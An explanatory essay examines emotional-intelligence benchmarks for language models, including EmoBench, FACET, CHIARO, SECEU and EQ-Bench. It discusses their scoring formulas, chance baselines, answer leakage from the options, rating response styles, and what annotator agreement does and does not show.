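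For the application questions, the writers tried to make every option plausible, and the gold label is the option that four team members rated most effective on average. When two options seemed equally good, the writers changed one so that it would work in general but not in the situation described. In an example from the guidelines, Robert lends a friend an old T-shirt that he had meant to throw out, and the friend loses it. The options are to express forgiveness, ask for a replacement, say that it's okay because the shirt had no value to him, or never lend this friend anything again. The gold label is to say that the shirt had no value. Forgiveness would be a decent answer to almost any question about a friend's mistake, so the item tests whether a model takes into account that Robert didn't want the shirt.

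But plausible distractors also make a key easier to dispute. Lv and colleagues had this problem with FACET's questions about social situations, which each have several sensible options. In one, you are the best man at a wedding and saw the groom behave promiscuously at his bachelor party. You don't know what the couple have agreed about such behavior. The day before the ceremony, the bride, who is also a close friend, asks whether you noticed anything unusual. The gold label is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Lv and colleagues prefer this answer because it protects the people involved without making an accusation that could be mistaken. But one distractor, suggesting that she talk to the groom, makes no accusation either.

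### Scoring and chance

A model gets credit for an EmoBench understanding item only if it picks both the right emotion and the right cause. With six options for each question, as in the award example, random guessing would get both right 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 of the time, or about 2.8%. Sabour and colleagues report a similar random baseline of 2.6% on these items, and 24% on the application questions.

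Requiring two right answers makes lucky guesses rare, but it also lowers the scores of good models. If a model answers 77% of the emotion questions and 77% of the cause questions correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it scores 0.77 × 0.77, or about 59%. So scores of 59% for understanding and 77% for application could reflect the same accuracy per question. Sabour and colleagues found that all the models did worse on understanding, and cite the double requirement as one reason.

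Language models also tend to favour certain positions in a list, regardless of the options' content. To counter this *position bias*, the researchers tested each question with its options in four orders, the original and three shuffled versions, and averaged the accuracy. For each order, they put the question to the model five times and took its most frequent answer. Shuffling mattered because the right answers were not evenly spread over the letters. Always choosing the most common letter would have scored 37% on the application questions.

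Averaging scores over the four answer orders removes the advantage a model can get from choosing one letter too often, but it hides how consistent the model's answers are across orders. A model that answers half the items correctly in every order gets 50%, and so does one that answers every item correctly in only two of the four orders. Counting only the items a model gets right in all four orders would give the first model 50% and the second 0%.

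### GPT-4's scores and the human baseline

GPT-4 was the best model in 2024, scoring 59.75% on understanding and 75.5% on application in English, and 54.12% and 73.75% in Chinese. ChatGLM3-66B came second in English, with 36% and 66%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made little difference. Sabour and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it mostly weighed the options one by one instead of following the events and the person's changing feelings.

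The 200 questions are also a sample, since the writers could have written 200 others. The *standard error* estimates how much the score would typically vary across question sets of the same size. For a proportion *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 75% on 200 questions, this gives √(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points, so a 95% range extends about 6 points either way. Repeating each question 20 times doesn't shrink this error, because the questions stay the same.

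The errors are larger for the separate categories. The table gives GPT-4's English understanding scores, with item counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Category | Items | GPT-4's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex emotions | 49 | 72% | 6 points |
| Emotional cues | 28 | 71% | 9 points |
| Personal beliefs and experiences | 56 | 54% | 7 points |
| Perspective taking | 67 | 50% | 6 points |

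The 22-point gap between complex emotions and perspective taking is probably real. It suggests GPT-4 had less trouble with mixed or changing feelings than with keeping track of what each person knew, as in the question about Susan's mother. The sampling errors may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because the 200 items come from only 121 scenes, and a model that misreads a scene may answer wrongly about several people in it.

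The preprint's application scores for the Chinese model Baichuan2-53B are clearly a mistake and shouldn't be cited. They repeat its understanding scores digit for digit, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The first, 43.88%, is impossible because each application category has 50 questions in four orders, so every score must be a multiple of 0.5%. The scores would also put the model far below the smaller Baichuan2-13B, which scored 54%.

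For a human baseline, Sabour and colleagues recruited 48 people with an average age of about 23. Twelve people took each of the four combinations of language and task, answering 30 questions each. On average, they scored higher than GPT-4 on both tasks, though GPT-4 came close on application. With 30 questions, the standard error for a score of 75% is about 8 points. People and models answered the same questions, which removes some of this uncertainty, but a small gap on so few questions is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse than people at application.

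The selection of participants also favoured the humans. The researchers accepted only volunteers who first answered all six EmoBench screening questions correctly. Someone who agrees with the key 90% of the time has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing, compared with 12% for someone who agrees 70% of the time. The score that Sabour and colleagues report as average human performance is therefore the average of young adults who had already shown that they agreed with the key.

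Researchers have since used EmoBench to test new training methods on other models. *Social-R1* (2026) reports results under EmoBench's category names for small models trained in social reasoning. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 64% over the six categories, and one with 8 billion averaged 70%. The larger one scored 62% on perspective taking, the weakest category for GPT-4, which led in 2024 but scored only 50% there. If *Social-R1* also required both the emotion and the cause to be right, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-4 in this category.

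Training can also teach a model the style of a test. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) generated new training questions in EmoBench's format so that it could evaluate the trained models directly on EmoBench. A higher score after such training may partly come from familiarity with the format, and a test in a different format would help show how much.

### Answers that leak from the options

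Shuffling the options does not remove clues in their wording. In the T-shirt question, the right answer is the longest option and the only one that gives a reason. A writer who wants one answer to be clearly best can easily add a few words to justify it, and a model can learn to look for such justifications. Tone can also reveal the answer if the gold label is usually the kindest option. Robert's question avoids this because simply forgiving is a wrong answer.

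Researchers can look for such clues by removing the question and showing a model only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) did this with general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared the results with a baseline of always picking the most common answer. A model that does much better than that baseline may be using flaws in the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes a model that found the right answer by picking the only option that wasn't a kitchen item. This method no longer worked when the researchers replaced that option with another kitchen item.

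The same trick would work on the shortened version of the question about the F, where pride is the only pleasant emotion. It would also work on a published item about someone who is afraid of heights but enjoys climbing the stairs inside a tall building. The options for that item are excitement, fear, disapproval and nervousness. Models from 2024 evidently didn't use the trick, since they generally got both items wrong, but later ones might. EmoBench's two baselines, random choice and the most common letter, wouldn't reveal its use.

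A model that scores well without seeing the question may be reasoning sensibly from the options, not just using shallow shortcuts. *Test-Time Reasoners* examined the reasoning of twelve models and found that they also eliminated options and recalled relevant facts. From Robert's four options, a thoughtful person could guess that a friend had lost a borrowed T-shirt, and then choose sensibly. A good score on an options-only test of emotional items would therefore show that the scene isn't needed, but someone would still have to read the model's reasoning to find out why.

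Checks on social benchmarks usually cover only part of the problem. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark based on videos of young children, reports that correct answers are spread about evenly across the letters in every type of multiple-choice question. This stops a model from gaining by favouring one letter, but it doesn't show whether the wording gives answers away. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) provides a muted copy of each of its 532 video clips, so researchers can check whether models answer just as well without the sound. *NICE* lists a control for flaws in the answer options for Social IQa, an older test of social common sense, but lists only checks by four people per item for EmoBench.

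### What later benchmarks changed

Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid most clues in the options by using the same list for every emotion question. In FACET, a model chooses from 62 emotions, so a blind guess at a single emotion is right 1.6% of the time, and the list contains no hint about the scene. However, the list includes annoyance, irritability, dissatisfaction, aversion and disgust, and Lv and colleagues require an exact match. GPT-5 scored 55% in English at predicting emotions from a situation, but some of its errors may be near misses between words that many people use interchangeably.

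The other is CHIARO, which Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) present in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*. Each of its 1,000 sentences describes one event that pleases one person and upsets another, such as a raffle that Maya wins and Lena loses. The options are always joy, pride, relief, gratitude and excitement for the pleased person, and anger, sadness, fear, disgust and embarrassment for the upset person. A model that wasn't shown the sentence could do little better than pick the most common emotion, which is right for 23% of the pleased people and 25% of the upset people.

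But this format reveals whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. EmoBench's question about the F would become much easier, because a list of five pleasant emotions would show that the F was good news. Models that chose delight for Susan's mother misjudged whether her feeling was pleasant, and CHIARO cannot detect that mistake. It tests finer distinctions, either among pleasant feelings or among unpleasant ones.

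Both teams also let models write drafts again, with more safeguards than in 2024. For FACET, experts designed templates, had OpenAI's o3 draft some items, and then rewrote those items. Claude Sonnet 4 used them as examples to produce more than 800 candidates, and the experts filtered and revised these down to 480. For CHIARO, GPT-5.2 turned posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts into short scenes. A program rejected any sentence that contained one of 71 words and phrases, such as "relieved", "smiles" or "tight jaw". This deals with the problem that spoiled GPT-4's drafts for EmoBench.

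Bommana and colleagues gave each emotion a required trigger to keep it recognisable without these words. Relief needs an earlier threat or worry that has gone away, joy needs something good that has already happened, and excitement needs something good that is still to come. Two annotators then labelled the scenes and settled disagreements by discussion.

The strongest model, GPT-5.5, scored 67.3 out of 100, with each emotion weighted equally. The two annotators scored 93.0, but they had settled the labels themselves. Much of the model's error came from answering "relief" too often. It recognised 96% of the relief scenes, but only 42% of its "relief" answers were right, and it recognised only 20% of the joy scenes. The STEU's question about Alfonso also requires distinguishing joy from relief.

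GPT-5.5 may be worse than people at telling these feelings apart, or it may use different conventions from the benchmark's, since its instructions didn't include the triggers. The published examples suggest that the conventions matter. The gold label is joy when Maya wins the raffle, but excitement when she receives an early acceptance email and reaches for her phone to call her mother. The good news has already arrived in the second scene too, so "joy" would fit the trigger list at least as well as "excitement" does.

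Translation can change an item even when the writers check it. In a FACET question about hidden emotions, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. When he denies it, she replies that he and the ex are chatting so happily and asks, "do you want me to avoid it?" She seems to be sarcastically offering to leave them alone, but the English barely conveys this. Lv and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back into Chinese, but this can miss such problems because an awkward literal phrase can turn back into good Chinese. GPT-5 scored 58% on the hidden-emotion questions in Chinese and 32% in English, and some of that gap may come from the translation.

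## Can rating the strength of emotions replace picking one answer?

When a benchmark accepts only one emotion word, a near miss scores the same as a wild guess. On FACET, for example, "irritability" scores no higher than "joy" when the gold label is "annoyance". Some benchmarks instead ask how strongly a character feels each of several emotions. A partly right answer can then get partial credit, and the gold label can show that a character feels both relief and guilt. But someone has to choose a number for each emotion, such as whether the guilt is a 3 or a 5.

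### Dividing ten points

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this format for models with a test called the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU). Each of its 40 items describes a short scene, and the test-taker divides ten points among four plausible emotions. In one scene, a woman's model aeroplane falls from the sky a minute after take-off, and she then finds a part she could improve.

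The key is the average answer of 541 Chinese university students, whose mean age was 22. For the aeroplane, they gave 3.56 points to "expectant", 3.09 to "excited", 1.78 to "joyful" and 1.57 to "frustrated". This is consensus scoring applied to numbers. If *a* stands for the test-taker's four ratings and *k* for the key's, the score on an item is the straight-line distance between them:

distance = √((*a*₁ − *k*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *k*₂)² + (*a*₃ − *k*₃)² + (*a*₄ − *k*₄)²)

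Suppose a reader thinks the woman is mainly expectant, with a little excitement and a little frustration, and answers 6, 2, 0, 2. The distance is √(2.44² + 1.09² + 1.78² + 0.43²), or about 3.24. The SECEU score is the average distance over the 40 items, so lower is better. The students' scores averaged 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.822, and ranged from 1.40 to 6.29.

Wang and colleagues then converted the distances to an "EQ" with the same scale as an IQ:

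EQ = 100 + 15 × (2.79 − score) / 0.822

A test-taker as close to the key as the average student gets 100, and one who is a standard deviation closer gets 115. GPT-4's distance of 1.89 works out at about 116, which Wang and colleagues report as 117, presumably from unrounded figures. These are some of their results from 2023:

| Model | Average distance | EQ | Share of students it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
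| GPT-4 | 1.89 | 117 | 89% |
| text-davinci-003 | 2.01 | 114 | 83% |
| Claude | 2.46 | 106 | 61% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.63 | 103 | 52% |
| Babbage | 2.78 | 100 | 44% |
| Koala | 3.72 | 83 | 13% |

The comparison somewhat favours the models, because Wang and colleagues tried several prompts on the OpenAI models and reported each model's best result, while the students had no such help.

### Why a flat answer does so well

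Babbage's score looks odd because this small early model matched the average student, even though it could not answer any of the 40 items until the researchers added extra prompting, such as worked examples. Paech (2023), who introduced EQ-Bench partly in response to SECEU, objected that weak models scored close to the human mean.

The way the key is built could explain this, because an average is usually flatter than the individual answers. Suppose half the sample thinks the woman who went quiet at dinner is hurt and gives all ten points to that, while the other half gives all ten to tiredness. The key is then five points for each. A test-taker who answers 5 and 5 gets a perfect score, although nobody in the sample gave that answer and everyone in it is about 7.1 points from the key.

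On both of SECEU's printed items, a test-taker could come fairly close to the key without reading the scene. Someone who ignored the aeroplane story and gave every emotion 2.5 points would be 1.69 from the key, about half the distance of the reader who answered 6, 2, 0, 2. The same flat answer is 1.12 from the key on the other item, which describes a woman with a probably incurable tumour and lists desperation, fear, helplessness and sadness. If the remaining 38 items were like these two, a test-taker who never read a scene would have an EQ of about 125, well ahead of GPT-4 and level with the best of the 541 students. The other items may have more lopsided keys, and Babbage may not have answered this way, but a low distance on items like these two is poor evidence that a model understood the story.

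The same effect weakens Wang and colleagues' evidence for their key. They recruited three experts they considered highly emotionally intelligent: a human resources professional, a specialist in psychological testing and a psychology professor. Each did better than at least 73% of the students, and the experts' average score beat 99%. If one expert was only at the 73rd percentile, the average of three separate distances could hardly reach the 99th, so the researchers probably averaged the experts' ratings before scoring them. Averaging almost any three people's ratings would bring them closer to the crowd's average.

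SECEU also has high reliability (Cronbach's alpha of 0.94), which means that people who did well on some items tended to do well on the others. Skill would produce that pattern, but so would a habit of spreading points evenly, because that helps on many items.

Wang and colleagues questioned what the scores meant, so they checked whether each model did well and badly on the same items as people. Koala had the lowest EQ in the table but resembled people most, with a correlation of 0.43. Babbage's correlation was −0.12. They concluded that some models reached human scores in a different way from people. That is plausible, but people did not share much of a pattern for the models to match, since the average student's pattern correlated with the rest of the sample's at only 0.20.

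Paech also thought that using the students' average ratings as the answer key might limit what the test can measure, because a model that understood a scene better than they did would lose marks.

Paech's remaining objection was that the ratings had to add up to ten, which penalises models for poor arithmetic. Wang and colleagues reduced this penalty by rescaling answers with the wrong total. They also corrected negative ratings, changing −4, −2, −2, 2 to 0, 2, 2, 6. But a model still had to keep track of a total while judging the emotions, and correcting negative ratings can make a nonsensical reply look reasonable.

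### Free ratings and one author's key

EQ-Bench kept the four emotions but changed most of the other features of the test. GPT-4 wrote dialogues showing people in conflict, and the tested model rates how strongly one character feels each emotion from 0 to 10. The ratings don't have to add up to a set total. Paech deliberately chose diverse emotions for each dialogue and personally set the answer key. The first version had 60 questions.

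The *EQ-Bench* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a tool that runs benchmarks, reproduces one of the items. In it, Robert calls Claudia an idealist and asks her to be practical for once, and she accuses him of bulldozing. The model rates how remorseful, indifferent, affectionate and annoyed one of them feels. These emotions are much easier to tell apart than desperation and helplessness, so a reader has good reason to rate some high and others zero.

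To score an answer, the program first *normalises* the ratings, which means scaling them so that they add up to ten. It then adds up the differences from the key, ignoring their signs, and subtracts the total from ten:

score = 10 − (|*s*₁ − *k*₁| + |*s*₂ − *k*₂| + |*s*₃ − *k*₃| + |*s*₄ − *k*₄|)

Here *s* stands for the scaled ratings. If a model answers 6, 0, 7, 7, the total is 20, so the program halves every rating:

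| | Emotion 1 | Emotion 2 | Emotion 3 | Emotion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rating | 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Scaled rating | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Key | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The differences add up to 4, so the model scores 6 out of 10. A flat answer becomes 2.5 for each emotion. Its differences add up to 8, so it scores 2, much worse than on SECEU's printed items. One person's key can be lopsided in a way that an average of 541 people rarely is. The penalty for a flat answer varies from item to item, though. Version 1's key for Robert and Claudia's dialogue is 2, 3, 0, 5, and a flat answer to it scores 4.

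The drawback is that the score now depends on how one person read the dialogue. Suppose another careful reader had set the key for the scene in the table at 3, 0, 4, 3, because the first emotion seemed stronger and the fourth weaker. The model's answer would then differ from the key by only 1 point in total and score 9 instead of 6. Under Paech's key, that reader's own ratings would also score 6.

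EQ-Bench has a case like this. Version 2 changes the key for Robert and Claudia's dialogue to 0, 6, 0, 7. The character who felt some remorse in the old key now feels none. Scaled to sum to ten, the new key becomes roughly 0, 4.6, 0, 5.4, which would score 6 out of 10 under version 1's rules. One item can't show how common such differences are, but on this one, a model that scores 6 may have given ratings as good as those in the benchmark's revised key. To learn what a 6 means in general, researchers would need to score other careful readers on the test.

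### What a 7 means to different people

Paech normalised the ratings because people have different ideas of what deserves a 10, according to the EQ-Bench (2023) documentation. Without normalising, a model that happened to use the scale as Paech does would score higher than its understanding deserved. Normalising keeps only the relative strength of the ratings.

Normalising the ratings removes the absolute strength of the emotions. A model that rates a character as very slightly annoyed might answer 0, 0, 0, 1, while one that rates the character as furious answers 0, 0, 0, 10. Normalising turns both answers into 0, 0, 0, 10. In a real conversation, the difference between slight annoyance and fury would matter a good deal.

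Normalising also removes only some of the differences in how people use a scale. If one person's ratings are always double another's, it removes the difference completely. But if someone agrees with the model in the table and rates every emotion two points higher, answering 8, 2, 9, 9, the scaled ratings are about 2.9, 0.7, 3.2, 3.2, and the score falls from 6 to 4.9.

Psychologists call such habits *response styles*. People with an *acquiescent* style tend to agree with everything or rate everything high, and people with an *extreme* style prefer the ends of the scale. In *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* (2022), Fontaine, Sekwena and colleagues tried to separate these habits from ability, using eleven tests and 2,303 people. In one sample, 828 Dutch-speaking Belgians rated all five emotions in each of the STEU's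 42 questions instead of choosing one. For example, they could agree that Alfonso would feel both relief and joy.

Fontaine and colleagues looked for the main ways in which the ratings rose and fell together. They identified ability by the tendency of people who rated the better answers higher to rate the worse ones lower. The "better" answers were those that the whole sample rated higher on average, so the ability score still measures agreement with a crowd. They identified acquiescence by the tendency of some people to rate nearly everything higher than others did. On the STEU, acquiescence was at least as consistent from rating to rating as ability, with a reliability of 0.97 compared with 0.95. On six sections of the original MSCEIT, the reliability of acquiescence was only 0.00 to 0.64, so the habit evidently matters more in some tests than in others.

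Extreme ratings were partly a sign of ability. People with higher ability scores used the ends of the scale more, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.73. Someone who is sure that Clara is happy about her gift has good reason to rate happiness as high as possible and boredom as low as possible. A scoring method that treated all extreme ratings as a habit would therefore discard some of the skill it was meant to measure.

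Mayer and colleagues dropped most of the rating scales from the MSCEIT when they revised it. The original test used five-point ratings in three of its four branches, but they concluded that differences in how people used the scale had created patterns in the results unrelated to emotional skill. The MSCEIT 2 uses mainly multiple choice and ranking, and presents the few remaining ratings as multiple-choice questions. Ranking is a sensible compromise because a test-taker can put irritation below rage without deciding whether irritation is a 2 or a 3.

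They may not have lost much by the change. Fiori and colleagues found that several items on the original test worked as right-or-wrong questions, because they were so easy that few people chose the answers that earned partial credit. The scale might have been more useful with harder items, so this finding is evidence against those items more than against ratings in general.

### EQ-Bench's second version

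Paech instead kept the free ratings in version 2 and dropped the normalising. According to EQ-Bench's documentation, normalising handled some unusual answers badly, and several models had scores far out of line with their results on other major benchmarks. One, Mixtral 8x7B, scored unusually low. Such an outlier may well be due to a scoring fault, but the model could also be good at other things and bad at reading people. If a developer changes the scoring until such outliers disappear, the new scores' agreement with other benchmarks becomes weaker evidence that the scores are right.

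Version 2 compares the raw ratings with a key on the full 0–10 scale. It counts differences of 5 or more in full and reduces smaller ones along a curve, on the reasoning that they may reflect a different use of the scale. It then adjusts the result so that random answers average 0 and a perfect match earns 100.

The new key for Robert and Claudia's dialogue, 0, 6, 0, 7, can illustrate how the curve affects scores. Suppose one model answers 2, 4, 2, 5, missing every rating by 2, and another answers 0, 6, 8, 7, matching the key except that it rates affection 8 instead of 0. The differences add up to 8 for both models, but the program reduces each of the first model's differences and leaves the second model's single difference unchanged. That seems fair, since a model that rates affection so high in this quarrel has probably misread the dialogue.

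The curve also helps models that hedge. A model that answers 3 for every emotion misses the four ratings by 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the program reduces all four differences even though the answers reflect no judgment about the dialogue. Version 2 therefore brings back a little of what was wrong with SECEU.

Paech also enlarged the test from 60 questions to 171 because version 1's scores were too sensitive to trivial changes. Repeated runs gave nearly the same score when nothing changed, but a slightly different prompt format or a compressed copy of the same model could move the score by more than any real change in ability would explain. This is a disadvantage of ratings compared with multiple choice, because a small disturbance can easily turn a 6 into a 7 but seldom makes a model switch from option A to option B. Adding questions helps because some of the random shifts cancel out, and Paech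 found version 2 considerably more stable.

To add questions in version 2, Paech selected dialogues less strictly. GPT-4 had written 200 dialogues, and Paech picked the 60 most coherent and challenging for version 1. Version 2 uses 171 of the 200, so most of its questions are ones that Paech had first passed over.

Version 2 at first also let models revise their ratings, and counted whichever set scored higher overall. Revision improved the score only 8% of the time and lowered it by 2.95% on average. Paech switched it off by default in version 2.1, which made the test cheaper to run and hardly affected the scores. It is unclear whether the revised ratings reflected a worse understanding of the dialogues or only matched the answer key less closely.

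### After the rating format

By 2025, EQ-Bench's website listed the rating test as "Legacy", next to a new version built on role-play and longer analysis. In the documentation for EQ-Bench 3, Paech says it aims to measure *active* emotional intelligence and contrasts the new tasks with "knowledge-based or short-answer questions". A model could rate Claudia's annoyance perfectly and then say something that made it worse, which is a good reason to add conversations to a benchmark. Ratings may still be a good way to test what a model knows about feelings, which a developer might want to check separately.

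AttuneBench also keeps ratings, but takes them from participants instead of an author's answer key. Models predict how strong a participant's emotions were during a conversation, and the benchmark measures their average error against the strength the participant recorded.

Response styles are still a problem, because one participant's 4 may be another's 2. A model could understand two people equally well and still get a worse score for the one who uses the scale unusually. The researchers could check for this by having every participant rate the same few scenes before the conversations begin. Someone who rated all of them high would probably rate their own feelings high too, and the scoring could adjust for that.

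## What does agreement among annotators show?

People use rating scales differently and disagree about which answer is right when an item allows only one. Benchmark makers therefore often report how well their *annotators*, the people who label the items, agreed. For EmoBench's 200 application questions, which ask what to do or say, Sabour and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.852 among four annotators and conclude that most of these questions have an objectively correct answer. A kappa that high shows that the annotators mostly chose the same options, but it is weaker evidence that those options were right.

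### How Fleiss' kappa works

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all items. Four annotators make six pairs. If all four choose the same option, all six pairs agree. If they split 3–1, only the three pairs within the majority agree, so the item counts as 0.5. If they split 2–2, two of the six pairs agree, so the item counts as 0.33.

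*P*ₑ is the share of pairs that would agree by chance. Researchers calculate it by squaring each option's share of all answers and adding the squares. If the annotators used four options equally often, *P*ₑ is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. The top of the formula is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

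If the four options were equally popular, EmoBench's kappa implies that pairs of annotators agreed about 89% of the time (0.25 + 0.852 × 0.75 = 0.889). In a 3–1 split, half the pairs disagree, so if every disagreement was of this kind, about 22% of the items (0.111 / 0.5), or 44 of the 200 questions, had a dissenter. If the splits were all 2–2, there were about 33 of them. The options weren't quite equally popular, since the most common letter was correct on 37% of the questions, but allowing for this changes the 89% by less than a percentage point.

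### How four annotators made one label

Each EmoBench annotator had one point to divide among the options in steps of 0.25, so someone who found two options plausible but preferred the first could give them 0.75 and 0.25. Sabour and colleagues averaged the four annotators' points for each option and chose the option with the highest average as the gold label.

An average can turn a near-tie into a single correct answer. Suppose Priya has just failed her driving test for the third time, and an item asks what her flatmate should do. Four annotators might divide their points like this:

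| Annotator | Ask if she wants to talk | Offer to practise with her | Tell a joke | Leave her alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.06 |

The gold label is asking her if she wants to talk, so a model that offers to practise gets no credit. If the fourth annotator had moved one quarter-point from talking to practising, offering to practise would have been the gold label.

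EmoBench probably has few such items, because its writers changed one of the options whenever two seemed equally good. This improved the questions but also raised the kappa, which was presumably calculated after the changes. Sabour and colleagues also used only situations that all the annotators had experienced, which they concede limited the range of topics and relationships. People who have been through similar situations may agree more easily on what helps than people who haven't.

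Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. Two of the four had written or revised the item, and the other two had not seen it before. Suppose the writer and the reviser always chose the intended answer, and each newcomer independently chose it 89% of the time. Across all pairs of annotators, agreement would be about 89%, as in EmoBench, but the two newcomers would agree with each other on only about 79% of the items, with a kappa of about 0.72. The real newcomers may have agreed more often than that, but we can't tell from the combined figure.

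Sabour and colleagues respond to the worry about subjectivity by saying that they designed one option to be clearly more effective than the others. This is a reasonable way to write a test, and the kappa is decent evidence that they succeeded by their own standards. But the agreement then comes partly from how they wrote the options, so it doesn't show that people would agree about Priya, or about any other situation in which two replies are about equally good.

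For the understanding questions, four team members checked each emotion and cause and agreed that it was the only correct option. Checking a proposed answer is easier than choosing one independently. *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) shows how much a visible answer can matter. Its annotators read short descriptions and marked how the person in each had judged an event, for example whether they felt responsible for it. When the annotators could see the emotion label, agreement improved greatly, to a kappa of 0.83.

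A visible label doesn't always increase agreement. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) describes one case in which the label helped annotators agree on how certain a person with a new job had felt. In another, about a parent who had missed a daughter's bad mood, it added new disagreements. The label gives annotators real information about the event, so any extra agreement isn't necessarily wrong, but their judgments are no longer independent once they have all seen it.

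### Labelling text that nobody wrote for a test

Annotators agree much less about ordinary writing. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 people label about 58,000 Reddit comments with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. Three people labelled each comment without seeing where on Reddit it came from, and two more labelled it if the first three had no emotion in common. At least two people agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three agreed on one for only 31%.

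Demszky and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, the two-person version of the measure, for each emotion. It ranges from 0.095 for grief to 0.749 for gratitude, and averages about 0.29 over the 27 emotions. Agreement tended to be highest for emotions signaled by particular words, such as "thanks" for gratitude or "lol" for amusement. High agreement on a label can therefore mean that the item was easy.

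Kappa can also be low when annotators almost always agree, if the label is rare. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 1,000 comments as grief, but have only one comment in common. They agree on 982 comments, or 98.2%. By chance they would agree on 98.02% (0.01² + 0.99²), so kappa is only 0.09. This low value reflects how rarely they marked the same comments as grief, but it doesn't mean they disagreed about most of the comments.

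The gap between GoEmotions' agreement score of 0.29 and EmoBench's 0.852 mostly reflects differences in the tasks rather than in the annotators' skill. GoEmotions annotators labelled Reddit comments without seeing their context and could choose several of 28 labels. EmoBench annotators chose from a handful of options that colleagues had already adjusted.

For their training and test sets, Demszky and colleagues dropped any label that only one person had chosen, then removed the roughly 4,000 comments left without a label. The MSCEIT 2 developers similarly removed disputed items. Demszky and colleagues did publish everyone's individual answers, including those for the removed comments, and later researchers have found them useful.

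### Checking the labels again

Annotators can agree on a wrong label. In an audit reported by The Next Web (2022), the data-labelling company Surge AI asked its own workers whether the labels on 1,000 random GoEmotions comments were reasonably accurate. They found strong errors in 308. The comment "hell yeah my brother" was labelled annoyance, "These 2 are repulsive little kids" approval, and a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's food love.

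Surge AI sells labelling services, so it had a commercial reason to find fault with a rival method. Its workers also saw each existing label before judging it, so the 31% can't be taken as an exact error rate. But the labels in the published examples are hard to defend as alternative readings. Surge AI blamed the errors on missing context and the annotators' unfamiliarity with American slang, both of which can lead several people to the same mistake. The blog post *Bad Labels* also reports that comments with clearly wrong labels were surprisingly easy to find, but does not count them.

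Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues used a fairer comparison in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 label samples from GoEmotions and two other datasets, and kept the 990 texts on which its labels differed from the original ones. They showed both sets of labels to 59 American evaluators without revealing their sources. The evaluators consistently preferred GPT-4's labels.

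Niu and colleagues left out the texts on which the two sources matched, so the evaluators' preference for GPT-4's labels doesn't mean that most of the original labels are wrong. The evaluators could also prefer one label when both were acceptable. In one of the three datasets, people describe their own emotional experiences, and an evaluator who prefers GPT-4's label there may be mistaken about what the writer felt. Even so, the evaluators should have had no consistent preference if the original labels were as convincing as GPT-4's.

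In some material, labelling errors seem to be less common than differences of interpretation. *EmoS* (2026), a benchmark that also includes video, relabelled MELD, an older set of television dialogue. It attributes only a small fraction of its changes to errors in the original labels, and others to disagreements between annotators. An audit that only counts changed labels would not separate errors from disagreements.

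Agreement within one dataset also doesn't guarantee that its labels mean the same as those in another. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained a model on three datasets at once, with a separate output for each, and ran every output on the same 2,765 texts. The output trained on the BRIGHTER dataset classified 71% of the texts as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions classified 8% as fearful. Yet both ranked the texts by fear in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Öhman and Koufakou attribute much of the gap to how common the fear label was in each dataset, which a simple adjustment can largely correct. For surprise, one pair of outputs had a correlation of only 0.33, so they differed on which texts expressed surprise, and changing the classification threshold would not fix that.

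### Readers and writers

Annotators usually read a text and guess what its writer felt. Some researchers have also asked the writers, so that the annotators' answers can be scored against the writers' own reports, a method called target scoring. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives the example of someone who wrote, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt." Most readers took this as sad, but the writer had felt proud. Kappa for those readers would have been high even though their label did not match what the writer felt.

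For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who labelled their own posts with GoEmotions' 28 categories. Six other people then labelled each post. The kappa between the readers' majority answer and the writer's ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, across human readers and language models. The average F1 score, which is lowered by both wrong and missed labels, was about 0.3 out of a possible 1 for people and 0.40 for five language models from 2023 and 2024.

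Part of the problem was that the posts didn't contain enough information. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley face, and reported love, excitement and optimism, a combination no reader could be expected to guess exactly. Li and colleagues also suspected that some writers had labelled their posts carelessly, and found several who chose "neutral" for posts with obvious emotional cues. A writer's label is better evidence of the writer's feelings than a reader's label, but only if the writer took the question seriously.

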